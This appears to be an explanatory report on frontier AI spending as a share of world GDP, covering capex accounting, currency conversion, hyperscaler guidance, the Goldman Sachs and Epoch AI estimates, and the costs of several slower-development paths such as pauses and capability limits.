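# Frontier AI spending as a share of world GDP, and the costs and benefits of slower development

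## What counts as AI spending and what a slower path means

Frontier AI spending is the money that companies and governments put into building and running frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of them. Building and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Much of this compute belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run computing infrastructure at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Their spending has grown so fast since 2022 that economists now compare it with the GDP of whole countries and of the world.

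The share of world GDP spent on AI matters to the debate over how fast AI should develop. Some researchers and politicians want slower development so that safety work has time to catch up. Others argue that delay would mean giving up profits, scientific and medical benefits, or an advantage over rivals. Both sides cite very large sums of money that often measure different things.

### Kinds of spending

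Most headline estimates of AI spending measure capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Capex in any one year differs from the cost deducted from profit that year, because accountants spread an asset's price over its life as depreciation. A company that buys $10 billion of chips with a five-year life reports $10 billion of capex now, but its profit falls by only about $2 billion a year.

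Operating costs are a company's running expenses, such as electricity, salaries, repairs and data centre rent. Research and development (R&D) is defined by the purpose of the spending, so it overlaps with the other categories. It includes researchers' pay and the compute used to run experiments and produce new models.

These categories overlap, so adding them up would count some spending twice. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, the developer records an operating cost, much of it R&D, while the cloud company has already recorded the same chips as capex. Goldman Sachs's *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) leaves out financial leases where possible, because another company might already have reported the leased hardware, but some firms do not separate leases from purchases in their accounts.

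Multi-year commitments are promises to spend later, made in a contract or only in a press release. They may depend on finance, permits or customers not yet secured. They also overlap with capex, because a developer's promise to rent compute for several years may provide the income that lets a cloud company pay for the data center.

This spending also covers both training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, mostly to serve customers. The same chips can often do both, and a capex figure doesn't show how much goes to each. A $1 trillion estimate of AI investment therefore includes more than the cost of frontier training, and a plan to slow frontier training would directly affect only part of that investment.

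### What GDP measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that an economy adds in one year. A producer's value added is what it sells minus the inputs it uses up. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives the World Bank's definition of GDP, which is the sum of gross value added by all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies, with no deduction for depreciation.

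A hypothetical supply chain shows how value added differs from spending. A chip factory sells chips to a designer for $3 billion. The designer sells them to a cloud company for $10 billion, the cloud company rents them to an AI developer for $4 billion in the same year, and the developer sells its service to households for $5 billion. These payments add up to $22 billion. If we ignore electricity and other inputs, value added is $3 billion at the factory, $7 billion at the designer, $4 billion at the cloud company and $1 billion at the developer. We don't subtract the cost of the chips from the cloud company's value added, because they are a lasting asset and GDP doesn't deduct depreciation. Total value added is $15 billion, equal to the $10 billion of new equipment plus the $5 billion of services that households bought. Dividing the $22 billion by GDP would overstate the supply chain's share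 of GDP, because the payments count the factory's chips and the cloud rental twice.

Capex avoids most of those repeats, and part of it enters GDP directly as investment. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* sorts it into three parts of the national accounts: non-residential buildings, including the related power supply; equipment such as servers and cooling systems; and intangible investment such as software. But statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP. If an American company buys $10 billion of foreign servers, US investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, so the purchase itself doesn't change US GDP. Most of the high-tech hardware in US data centres is imported, and the article names Taiwan and Mexico as the main beneficiaries.

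For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so this gap closes. But capex as a share of world GDP still measures the scale of AI spending rather than its contribution to GDP. Some capex buys land or second-hand buildings, which are not new output. The engineers and factories would also have produced something else without the AI boom, so AI investment contributes only the difference. Its effect on growth depends on the change in spending rather than the level. If companies spent $1 trillion in both 2026 and 2027, the share would stay about the same, but the spending would add nothing directly to growth in 2027. Spending can also make up a much larger share of the change in demand than of its level. By the World Economic Forum article's estimate, data centres and related high-tech spending accounted for 80% of the *increase* in US final private domestic demand in the first half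 of 2025, though that increase was small and the measure does not subtract imports.

AI spending as a share of GDP is best read like the ratio of government debt to GDP. Dividing by GDP gives a sense of the spending's size, but the spending is not a subset of GDP.

### The basic sum

Goldman Sachs puts AI-related investment at about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. World GDP figures usually come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which forecasts the output of nearly every country twice a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) summarizes the country data from the IMF's newest forecasts, the October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and gives a world total of just over $128 trillion at market exchange rates. AI-related investment is therefore about 0.78% of world GDP.

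Goldman Sachs itself gives the share as 0.9%. Its article does not show the calculation, but at the October GDP figure, a 0.9% share would require about $1.15 trillion of spending, so the bank may have rounded its total down or used a smaller GDP figure. Both "close to 1%" and "about 0.8%" are fair descriptions of the same year.

A bigger difference comes from how currencies are converted. Market exchange rates convert yuan or rupees into dollars at the price currency traders pay. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) converts them according to what each currency buys at home. A haircut or a bus ride costs less in China than in the United States, so the same number of yuan converts to more dollars at PPP. US GDP is the same under both methods. China's GDP in 2026 is $21.55 trillion at market rates, according to Voronoi, but $44.55 trillion at PPP, as the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported in *2026全球經濟體排行！台灣衝上第20名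 印尼、印度成超狂黑馬* (2026).

For the world, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, has 2026 output at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) had slightly lower forecasts for the same year. Spending of $1 trillion gives these shares:

| Date of IMF forecast for 2026 | World GDP, market rates | AI share | World GDP, PPP | AI share |
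|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $123.6 trillion | 0.81% | $219.2 trillion | 0.46% |
| April 2026 | $126.3 trillion | 0.79% | $222.8 trillion | 0.45% |
| October 2026 | $128 trillion | 0.78% | about $226 trillion (market total scaled by April's ratio) | 0.44% |

A year of revisions moved the share by a few hundredths of a percentage point, while switching to purchasing power parity (PPP) cuts it by more than two-fifths.

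The PPP share in the table is also a little too low, because it converts world output at PPP but leaves AI spending at market rates. A consistent calculation would scale up spending in countries with lower prices. Goldman Sachs places roughly two-fifths of AI investment outside the United States. Applying China's conversion factor of about 2.07 to all of that investment would bring the share to 0.65%, but the true figure is probably well below this, since chips cost much the same everywhere.

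Economists disagree about which conversion suits which purpose. In *Europe, the US, and China* (2026), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel accepts PPP for comparing living standards but prefers market rates for economic power, which depends on what a currency can buy internationally. Paul Krugman favours PPP largely because exchange rates are volatile, but Frankel replies that PPP figures are volatile too. They rest on price surveys conducted only every three to six years, most recently for 2021, and successive rounds moved China's PPP output down by 40%, up by 21%, down by 16% and up by 5%. AI companies buy chips on a world market, mostly in dollars, so Frankel's reasoning supports using market rates to measure the scale of AI spending. The drawback is that currency movements affect the result. The IMF forecast assumes that real exchange rates stay roughly at their August 2026 average.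 If the dollar fell, world GDP in dollars would rise and the AI share would shrink even if AI spending stayed the same.

Inflation has a similar effect over time. In the IMF's April tables, world output in dollars grows by 6.9% in 2026, while real output at market exchange rates grows by only 2.6%. AI spending in dollars therefore has to rise by about 7% that year to keep its share of world GDP.

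The most common mistake is to divide several years of spending by one year of GDP. Goldman Sachs puts cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. The world produced about $463 trillion over those four years, on the IMF's April figures, so the average share was 0.39%. Dividing the same total by 2026 GDP alone gives 1.4%. The same mistake can be made with announced spending. A pledge of $600 billion over six years is $100 billion a year, which is 0.08% of 2026 world GDP, rather than the 0.47% that comes from counting the whole pledge in one year.

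### Opportunity cost

AI spending as a share of GDP measures how much money goes into AI, but not the opportunity cost. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, chips or time, and it depends on who is choosing.

For a firm, the cost of using a resource includes what it could have earned by using that resource another way. Suppose a developer owns a cluster of chips that it could rent out for $1 billion over three months, with the tenant paying for power. If it uses the cluster for a training run instead, and the electricity costs $100 million, the run costs the firm $1.1 billion. The original price of the chips is not counted because the firm has spent that money either way. For the same reason, moving compute to safety research can be expensive for a company with a full data centre, even when it has no new bill to pay.

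For an investor, the alternative to AI is another investment of similar risk. If $100 billion would earn 12% a year in AI and 8% elsewhere, an investor who stays out of AI gives up $4 billion a year, not $12 billion. Estimates of what a slowdown would cost shareholders are too high if they count all the missing AI profit without subtracting what the money would earn elsewhere.

The social cost of AI development is what society gives up for it, including the work of engineers and electricians, factory capacity, power and land. Part of the price of an AI chip is the seller's profit margin, which moves money between shareholders without using up resources, so it makes the social cost smaller than the amount spent. Harms that no company pays for, such as pollution or the risk of a serious accident, make the social cost larger. The World Economic Forum article describes AI investment as offsetting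 weakness elsewhere in the US economy. If some of the workers and machines used for AI would otherwise have been idle, society gave up less by using them.

A comparison with vaccines or clean energy belongs at this level, but it describes a real choice only if a government, a donor or the investors themselves would redirect the money. A hyperscaler that cancels a data centre is more likely to buy back shares than fund a vaccine programme. PPP also matters here, since a dollar spent on nurses' wages in a low-price country buys more care than it would in the United States.

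### Four kinds of slower path

A slower path is any plan that makes a given AI capability arrive later than it would at full speed, usually to allow more safety work. The phrase covers at least four plans. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year: $6 billion on training, $3 billion on inference and $1 billion on safety research.

The simplest slower path is a smaller budget. The developer cuts training spending to $4 billion and returns $2 billion to its investors. It loses or delays some capability and the income that would have followed. This frees money for other uses, and people usually mean this plan when they compare AI spending with other causes. By itself, the plan helps safety only by giving people more time, and the delay may be shorter than the cut suggests if researchers find ways to train with less compute.

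The developer could instead keep its $10 billion AI budget and move $2 billion out of training. This frees no money for vaccines or dividends, and AI spending as a share of GDP stays the same, but the company gives up some speed at the frontier. Using the $2 billion to serve customers may raise revenue in the short run, because the chips reach paying users sooner. Using it for safety research brings in little or no revenue directly, though it may prevent costly failures.

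A temporary pause stops frontier training until a set date or until developers meet some condition, such as passing a safety test. How much money this saves depends on who owns the chips. A developer that rents them by the hour can stop paying, while an owner saves mainly on power as its equipment ages, unless it switches the chips to inference. A pause can also shrink a developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A developer that is eight months ahead and pauses alone for six months has about two months left if its rival keeps the same pace. If both pause, it is still eight months ahead. Progress may speed up after a pause because chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime, which would make the final delay shorter than the pause.

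A capability limit restricts how capable AI systems may be but sets no schedule for developing them. Developers may train and sell anything below the limit, so spending can keep growing as more people use the permitted models. While the limit lasts, developers forgo the profits from more capable models, and users forgo the benefits. A company already at the limit could lose most of its future advantage, while one far below it loses nothing yet. Unlike a budget cut, a capability limit also requires a test of capability that developers cannot easily game. Pacing agreements, which deliberately control when AI above a given capability level is developed, can combine a limit with a pause, raising the limit in steps as safety work advances.

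## Company accounts: the share of world output

Four American companies account for most of the world's AI spending: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft. All four are publicly traded, so they report their capex every quarter and usually give investors a forecast for the year, called guidance.

### What the four largest spenders reported

After the October 2026 results, the four companies' guidance for the year added up to $720–740 billion, or 0.56–0.58% of a world GDP of $128 trillion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the figures below.

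| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

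The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier, but it depends on what each company counts. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) puts Amazon's capex for the same quarter at $75.9 billion. Microsoft's total was $45.2 billion, but its cash capex was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). With the lower figures for Amazon and Microsoft, the four companies spent about $202 billion. Meta's $34.9 billion also includes principal payments on finance leases, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and Meta (2026) used the same definition in its July guidance.

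Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for calendar 2026 fits its reported results well. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after net purchases of property and equipment, so those purchases came to $210.7 billion, up from $115.9 billion in the previous twelve months.

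To meet their combined guidance, the four companies need to spend about as much in the last quarter as in the third. Fitzgerald puts their spending from January to September at over $515 billion, which leaves $205–225 billion at most. Individual companies look less likely to match their own guidance. Alphabet needs to spend another $63–73 billion, which Rijo (2026) also calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta needs to spend $49–59 billion, at least 40% more than in the third quarter. Microsoft expects to spend over $50 billion. That leaves roughly $43 billion for Amazon, little more than half of its third-quarter spending. Amazon may therefore exceed its guidance while Alphabet or Meta falls short, though part of the gap exists because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending.

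Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion in October. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies and said demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The cut therefore looks more like a delay than a change of plan.

The companies have been vaguer about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Meta had given no figure for 2027 when it reported in July, according to Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes* (2026). Alphabet's forecast is partly backed by contracts. At the end of September it had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its capex for 2026, though these run over several years. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, unless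 there is serious "pacing" of the AI market.

### How the $1 trillion estimate works

Four companies' capex is too narrow a measure of world AI spending because it leaves out everyone else, and too broad because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs tried to correct both problems. Its economists started from $794 billion, the average of analysts' forecasts for the capex of US hyperscalers in 2026. The method amounts to this formula:

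AI investment = (H₂₀₂₆ − H₂₀₂₂) + P₂₀₂₆ + (O₂₀₂₆ − O₂₀₂₂) − L

H is the capex of US hyperscalers. The economists subtract its 2022 level because the bank's equity analysts believe that nearly all the increase since then has gone into AI. P is the capex of important private AI companies. These companies don't publish full accounts, so the economists take figures from media reports. They count all of this spending as AI. O is the capex of other listed companies, American and foreign, whose business depends on AI. The economists again count only spending above the 2022 level. L stands for finance leases, which they leave out where they can.

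The result is about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide. The economists finally divide this total by location, using the sites of announced projects, mostly those of US hyperscalers. They assume that most other companies build in a similar pattern, while the large Chinese and Korean companies invest outside the United States. This puts $581 billion of the total in the United States. The familiar $794 billion figure therefore understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US investment by about the same amount.

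Goldman Sachs gives the start and end of this calculation but not the size of each step, and the net change of $200 billion hides larger changes. Suppose the hyperscalers spent $150 billion in 2022 and the excluded leases come to $30 billion. The private companies and other listed companies would then have to add almost $390 billion to bring the total to $1 trillion. Nearly two-fifths of the estimate would come from companies whose accounts are harder to check than the hyperscalers', and some of that would rest on press reports.

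The bank then extended the estimate to 2028. The last column below shows its world shares recalculated with the October IMF figure for 2026, assuming the shares grow in the same proportion.

| Year | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP, as published | Share of world GDP, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 2028 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

The US share of 1.8% is $581 billion divided by GDP of about $32 trillion. The published world share of 0.9% probably uses a lower figure for world GDP rather than a larger total, since adding the missing $200 billion to the $794 billion gives only $994 billion.

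In both versions, most of the increase comes in 2027. Goldman Sachs reports that its US strategists consider analysts' forecasts for that year too conservative. Its economists also track indicators that could give early warning of a slowdown, such as imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and the cost of renting AI chips. All were near the top of their range since 2022. These readings are good evidence about the next few quarters, but are of little use for predicting 2028.

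### Is all the growth since 2022 AI?

The estimate depends on treating capex above the 2022 level as AI spending, which the companies' own statements mostly support. Amazon reported that its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in a year, and attributed the increase primarily to AI. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of that spending went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centres. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors.

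None of these statements gives an exact AI share, though. "Primarily" could mean 60% or 95%. Microsoft's processors include CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary business software as well as AI. Amazon's AI share is the most doubtful. Its $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. That is 65%, though Fitzgerald's text gives a figure of over 73%. AWS also needs servers for conventional computing, which chief executive Andy Jassy expects customers to buy more of as they buy more AI.

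Subtracting the 2022 level removes some of this other spending, but not its growth since then. Even without AI, a growing company would have built more warehouses and ordinary data centres by 2026, and paid higher prices for them. If non-AI capex at the hyperscalers was $150 billion in 2022 and grew by 10% a year, it would be about $220 billion in 2026. The estimate would then be $70 billion too high, and the world share would fall from 0.78% to 0.73%.

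The 2022 method can also underestimate AI spending, because some of the capex in 2022 was already for AI and companies have since moved money out of older projects. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta plans to shift investment from its loss-making virtual reality business to AI. When a company cuts its other spending, its AI investment grows by more than its total capex, and the 2022 method leaves out the difference.

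These problems affect the exact share more than its rough size. If a fifth of the $1 trillion were unrelated to AI, the rest would still be 0.63% of world GDP.

### Double counting and missing projects

If the bank's filter misses a finance lease, the same equipment can be counted in two companies' capex. For example, if a small cloud company buys $5 billion of servers and Microsoft records a finance lease on them, their combined capex is $10 billion for $5 billion of equipment.

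The quarterly accounts suggest that the problem is fairly small at the largest companies. The wider and narrower capex figures for Amazon and Microsoft differ by a combined $8.6 billion, about 4% of what the four companies spent in the third quarter. At that rate, the gap would be about $35 billion a year, or 0.03% of world GDP. This estimate is rough because part of the gap may reflect equipment that was delivered but not yet paid for, and because it excludes Meta's leases.

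Partnerships create the opposite problem. Meta has a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners must therefore provide about $33 billion, which won't appear in Meta's capex during construction. A count of world AI investment misses that money unless it includes the partners' spending. Such arrangements are becoming more common, according to research by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings, summarized in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). Company accounts may therefore become a less complete record of AI spending as that spending grows.

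### The two cross-checks

Because the estimate's assumptions are hard to verify, Goldman Sachs compared it with two others. The first takes the listed companies that supply the AI build-out and measures how far their gross profits, both actual and forecast, exceed what analysts projected in 2022. This extra profit serves as a proxy for the money that AI investors have spent. Gross profit is sales minus the direct cost of the goods sold, so, like value added, it avoids counting the same chips each time they are sold.

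The second check starts with US government data on the increase in AI-related investment. For other countries, the economists estimated investment from equipment imports, assuming the same ratio of imports to AI investment as in the United States. For example, if the United States imported 60 cents of equipment for every dollar it invested, a country that imported $30 billion of the same equipment would have invested about $50 billion.

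Each check puts AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. Profits, customs records and capex come from different sources, so a large double count in the capex data would probably have shown up as a disagreement between them. But the profit check and the main estimate both use 2022 as their starting point. If demand for ordinary computing has grown faster than analysts expected in 2022, both would include some of that growth as AI investment. The trade method also assumes that other countries import about as much per dollar of AI investment as the United States does. That could be far from true for Taiwan or South Korea, which make much of the equipment themselves.

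### Wider and narrower counts

Other forecasters add up the capex of a list of companies. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce covers nine: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the American cloud company Oracle, and four Chinese companies. It expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and $1.531 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026).

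Two forecasts come from parts of S&P Global, a financial data company. Gerut reports tech infrastructure spending of $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, using figures from S&P's Visible Alpha service, which collects analysts' forecasts. S&P Global Ratings studied Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. Gibson's headline gives a figure of more than $1.3 trillion for AI infrastructure investment "by 2027". This probably means in that year alone, since the Visible Alpha figures for 2026 and 2027 already total almost $2 trillion.

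The 2027 shares in the table are these totals divided by a world GDP of about $134 trillion, based on assumed growth of 5% in dollar terms from $128 trillion. Growth of 7% would lower the share calculated from TrendForce's total by only 0.02 percentage points.

| Forecast | 2026 | Share of world GDP | 2027 | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest companies (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 0.57% | about $1 trillion | 0.74% |
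| S&P's Visible Alpha | $790 billion | 0.62% | $1.2 trillion | 0.89% |
| S&P Global Ratings, six companies | – | – | over $1.3 trillion | 0.97% |
| TrendForce, nine companies | $957 billion | 0.75% | $1.531 trillion | 1.14% |
| All AI investment (Goldman Sachs, recalculated) | about $1 trillion | 0.78% | about $1.5 trillion | 1.13% |

TrendForce's figure for 2027 is $331 billion higher than Visible Alpha's, mostly because the two cover different companies. If TrendForce's nine companies grew at Visible Alpha's rate of 52% instead of 60%, they would spend about $1.45 trillion, so faster growth explains $77 billion of the gap. The other $254 billion comes from TrendForce's higher starting point in 2026, because it includes the Chinese companies and may define capex differently.

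The TrendForce and Goldman Sachs estimates are close partly by chance. TrendForce counts all capex at its nine companies, including warehouses and ordinary servers, but leaves out all other companies, such as private AI developers and smaller cloud companies. Goldman Sachs subtracts the 2022 level of spending and adds many of the missing companies. These two adjustments are about the same size, so they roughly cancel out.

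Counting only servers gives a much lower share. TrendForce expects the world's AI servers to be worth almost $920 billion in 2027, up by more than 90% from 2026, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). That would be 0.68% of world GDP, compared with at most 0.38% in 2026. The remaining AI investment goes into buildings, power supply, networks and other equipment.

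More spending doesn't always buy more compute. In October TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. 金融界 lists three main reasons: higher prices for complete systems, component shortages that raise quotes, and suppliers demanding prepayment to guarantee delivery. The first two make the same equipment more expensive, and the third moves payments to an earlier year. AI spending as a share of world GDP can therefore rise by almost a tenth of a percentage point without a matching rise in the number of chips.

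### China's part

The Chinese companies on TrendForce's list are ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce's $957 billion total combines their spending with that of the American companies. Subtracting the four largest American companies' spending guidance leaves roughly $217–237 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. If TrendForce counts the American companies' spending as they do, the Chinese companies' spending is at most 0.19% of world GDP.

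Oracle is a large spender too, so the true figure should be well below that. The $794 billion forecast for US hyperscalers may cover the same five American companies as TrendForce's list. If so, the Chinese companies would spend about $163 billion, or 0.13% of world GDP and about 0.8% of China's GDP at market exchange rates. This estimate is fragile because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If TrendForce's total for the American companies were 5% higher than the analysts' forecast, the Chinese figure would drop by about $40 billion, or a quarter.

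By comparison, AI investment in the United States is 1.8% of US GDP, though the two percentages differ in coverage. The US figure covers investment by all companies within the country and leaves out most non-AI capex. The Chinese figure includes non-AI capex and data centres abroad, but only for four companies, so it leaves out China's telecom operators, its chipmakers and AI developers such as Moonshot AI. Total Chinese AI investment could therefore be higher or lower than $163 billion, but it would have to be more than double that to match the US share of GDP.

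## National statistics, building costs and past investment booms

Company accounts show who pays for AI equipment but rarely where it is installed. American national statistics cover investment inside the United States no matter who owns the equipment, but they have no category for AI, so researchers have to separate it from ordinary computing. Researchers can also multiply the number of data centres that developers plan to build by the cost of building one. Published estimates for the United States range from 1.8% to about 4% of GDP, mostly because they differ in dates and coverage.

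### AI investment in official statistics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates US investment in the data centre build-out by adding three components:

AI investment = (C − s × GDP) + D + N

C is business investment in computers and related equipment, published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP. The term s is the share of GDP this investment would have reached if its 2015–2022 trend had continued. D is spending on data centre construction, from a Census Bureau survey. N is networking equipment, mainly the switches that connect servers.

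Suppose US GDP is $32 trillion and businesses spend 1.4% of it on computers, but that share would be 0.5% if the old trend had continued. Epoch AI would attribute the whole difference, 0.9% of GDP or $288 billion, to AI. If ordinary computing had instead grown to 0.6% of GDP, the AI figure would be $32 billion too high.

Epoch AI's baseline has the advantage of letting ordinary computer spending grow with the economy, whereas Goldman Sachs's August estimate subtracts a fixed dollar amount from 2022. But any error in the slope of Epoch AI's trend throws the baseline off by more each year, and the 2015–2022 period includes the pandemic, when many businesses bought computers for home working. If those purchases made the trend steeper, the method understates AI investment.

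Epoch AI makes its own estimate for networking equipment because the official series mixes data centre switches with telecom and office equipment. According to the market research firm IDC, Arista, a maker of network switches, has 19% of the world market for data centre Ethernet switches and gets 91% of its switch revenue from data centres. Epoch AI uses these shares and Arista's accounts to calculate a world market of about $36 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. It assigns 70% of that, or $25 billion, to the United States, then adds Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which do the same job with a different technology. The Ethernet part is less than 0.1% of US GDP, so even a large error in it would barely change the total.

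The computer series matters much more. Since mid-2023 it has grown in step with net US imports of AI processors and with Nvidia's sales to American customers, which is good evidence that AI explains the growth, though series that grow together can still differ in size. Epoch AI notes that Brandsaas and colleagues, who used a similar method in 2025, checked the official computer data against detailed records of planned projects.

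The excess over trend could still overstate or understate AI spending. Some of it may be ordinary business computing that grew faster than before. Or companies may have cut their ordinary computer budgets to pay for AI, in which case the excess is too small. Epoch AI doesn't subtract a trend from data centre construction, so that part includes buildings for conventional cloud services. The three components also leave out software, researchers' pay and power stations.

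Epoch AI uses current prices throughout. These suit a share of GDP, which compares spending and output in the same year's dollars, but they are a poor measure of how much the money buys. A dollar buys more computing each year because chips improve, but less building because construction costs are rising.

Government data also support the US part of Goldman Sachs's August estimate. The bank's count from company accounts relied on a guess about where companies were building. Government data gave nearly the same US total without relying on this guess, which suggests that the guess was fairly good.

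### Why a large boom adds little to measured growth

In November 2026 Goldman Sachs published a much higher forecast. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), the bank expects US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of GDP, up from just over $900 billion at the end of 2026. An annual rate is a short period's spending scaled up to a full year, so total spending in 2027 would be lower than $1.4 trillion. If spending rises steadily between the two dates, the total will be about $1.15 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP.

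A $500 billion increase in the annual rate equals about 1.5% of GDP. Yet the bank expects AI investment to add only 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth in 2027. Excluding semiconductors, the contribution is 0.2 points.

Imports are the main reason, since buying a foreign server does not change US GDP. GDP rises only when local workers install the server or a company sells services that run on it.

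Excluding semiconductors, Goldman expects AI to add 4.3 percentage points to the growth of business investment, which makes up about a seventh of US GDP. If American producers supplied everything, this would add about 0.6 points to GDP growth. Goldman's figure is 0.2 points, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the extra spending goes to foreign producers.

Semiconductor investment is also "undercounted in the business investment statistics", according to the bank, as quoted by Reuters. If customs records include an imported chip but the investment data omit its purchase, statisticians subtract the import without adding the matching investment, and GDP comes out too low. This would explain why the contribution triples when the bank includes semiconductors. The estimate of 0.2 points is therefore closer to what will appear in official growth figures, while 0.6 points is closer to what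 AI investment actually contributes. Higher prices account for some of the remaining gap, since economists remove inflation from GDP growth but not from a spending total.

AI investment also displaces other spending. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) summarizes work by Goldman economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, who find that hyperscalers and companies with large new bills for AI services cut back on other technology. Data centres also compete with other construction, and the boom raises borrowing costs for companies generally. Because switching from one kind of technology spending to another has little effect on GDP, gross AI spending overstates what the boom adds.

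Some economists describe AI as far more important to growth. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia University, told his business school's magazine in *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom* that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, made the milder claim in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that AI investment accounted for a substantial share of economic growth. Both claims can fit Goldman's figures if the economists counted investment before subtracting imports, or if growth was so weak at the time that a small contribution made up much of it. But without data centres, America would also have imported far fewer servers, so the recession claim probably goes too far.

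If companies kept AI investment flat in 2027 instead of raising it, US growth that year would be 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points lower as a direct result. Countries that make the equipment, such as Taiwan, would bear much of the remaining loss. A fall in investment would cause larger losses.

AI investment's boost to growth will also shrink even without a policy to slow development. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects AI investment's share of GDP to rise fastest in the first half of 2027. After that, spending can keep growing while adding less to growth each quarter.

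The same outlook raised the bank's global estimate to $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027. Those totals equal 0.86% and 1.34% of world GDP, up from 0.78% and 1.13% in the recalculated August figures.

### From one campus to $10.3 trillion

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), presented at a Brookings Institution conference in September, starts from the cost of a single site. Its typical site is an AI training campus that draws 200 megawatts of power, about as much as 170,000 American households.

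Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of that power, which leaves about 167 megawatts for computing. One of Nvidia's current AI racks (cabinets of connected servers) draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 of them. At $4 million each, the racks cost about $4.7 billion. The rest of the cost is as follows.

| Part of the campus | Cost for 200 megawatts | Cost per gigawatt |
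|---|---|---|
| AI racks | $4.7 billion | $23 billion |
| Other computing equipment, such as storage | $0.9 billion | $5 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

Meta's Hyperion, a data centre development of about 2 gigawatts, offers a partial check. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* puts its cost at around $30 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. That is far below $41 billion but close to the table's $13 billion for buildings and power, so it probably leaves out the chips.

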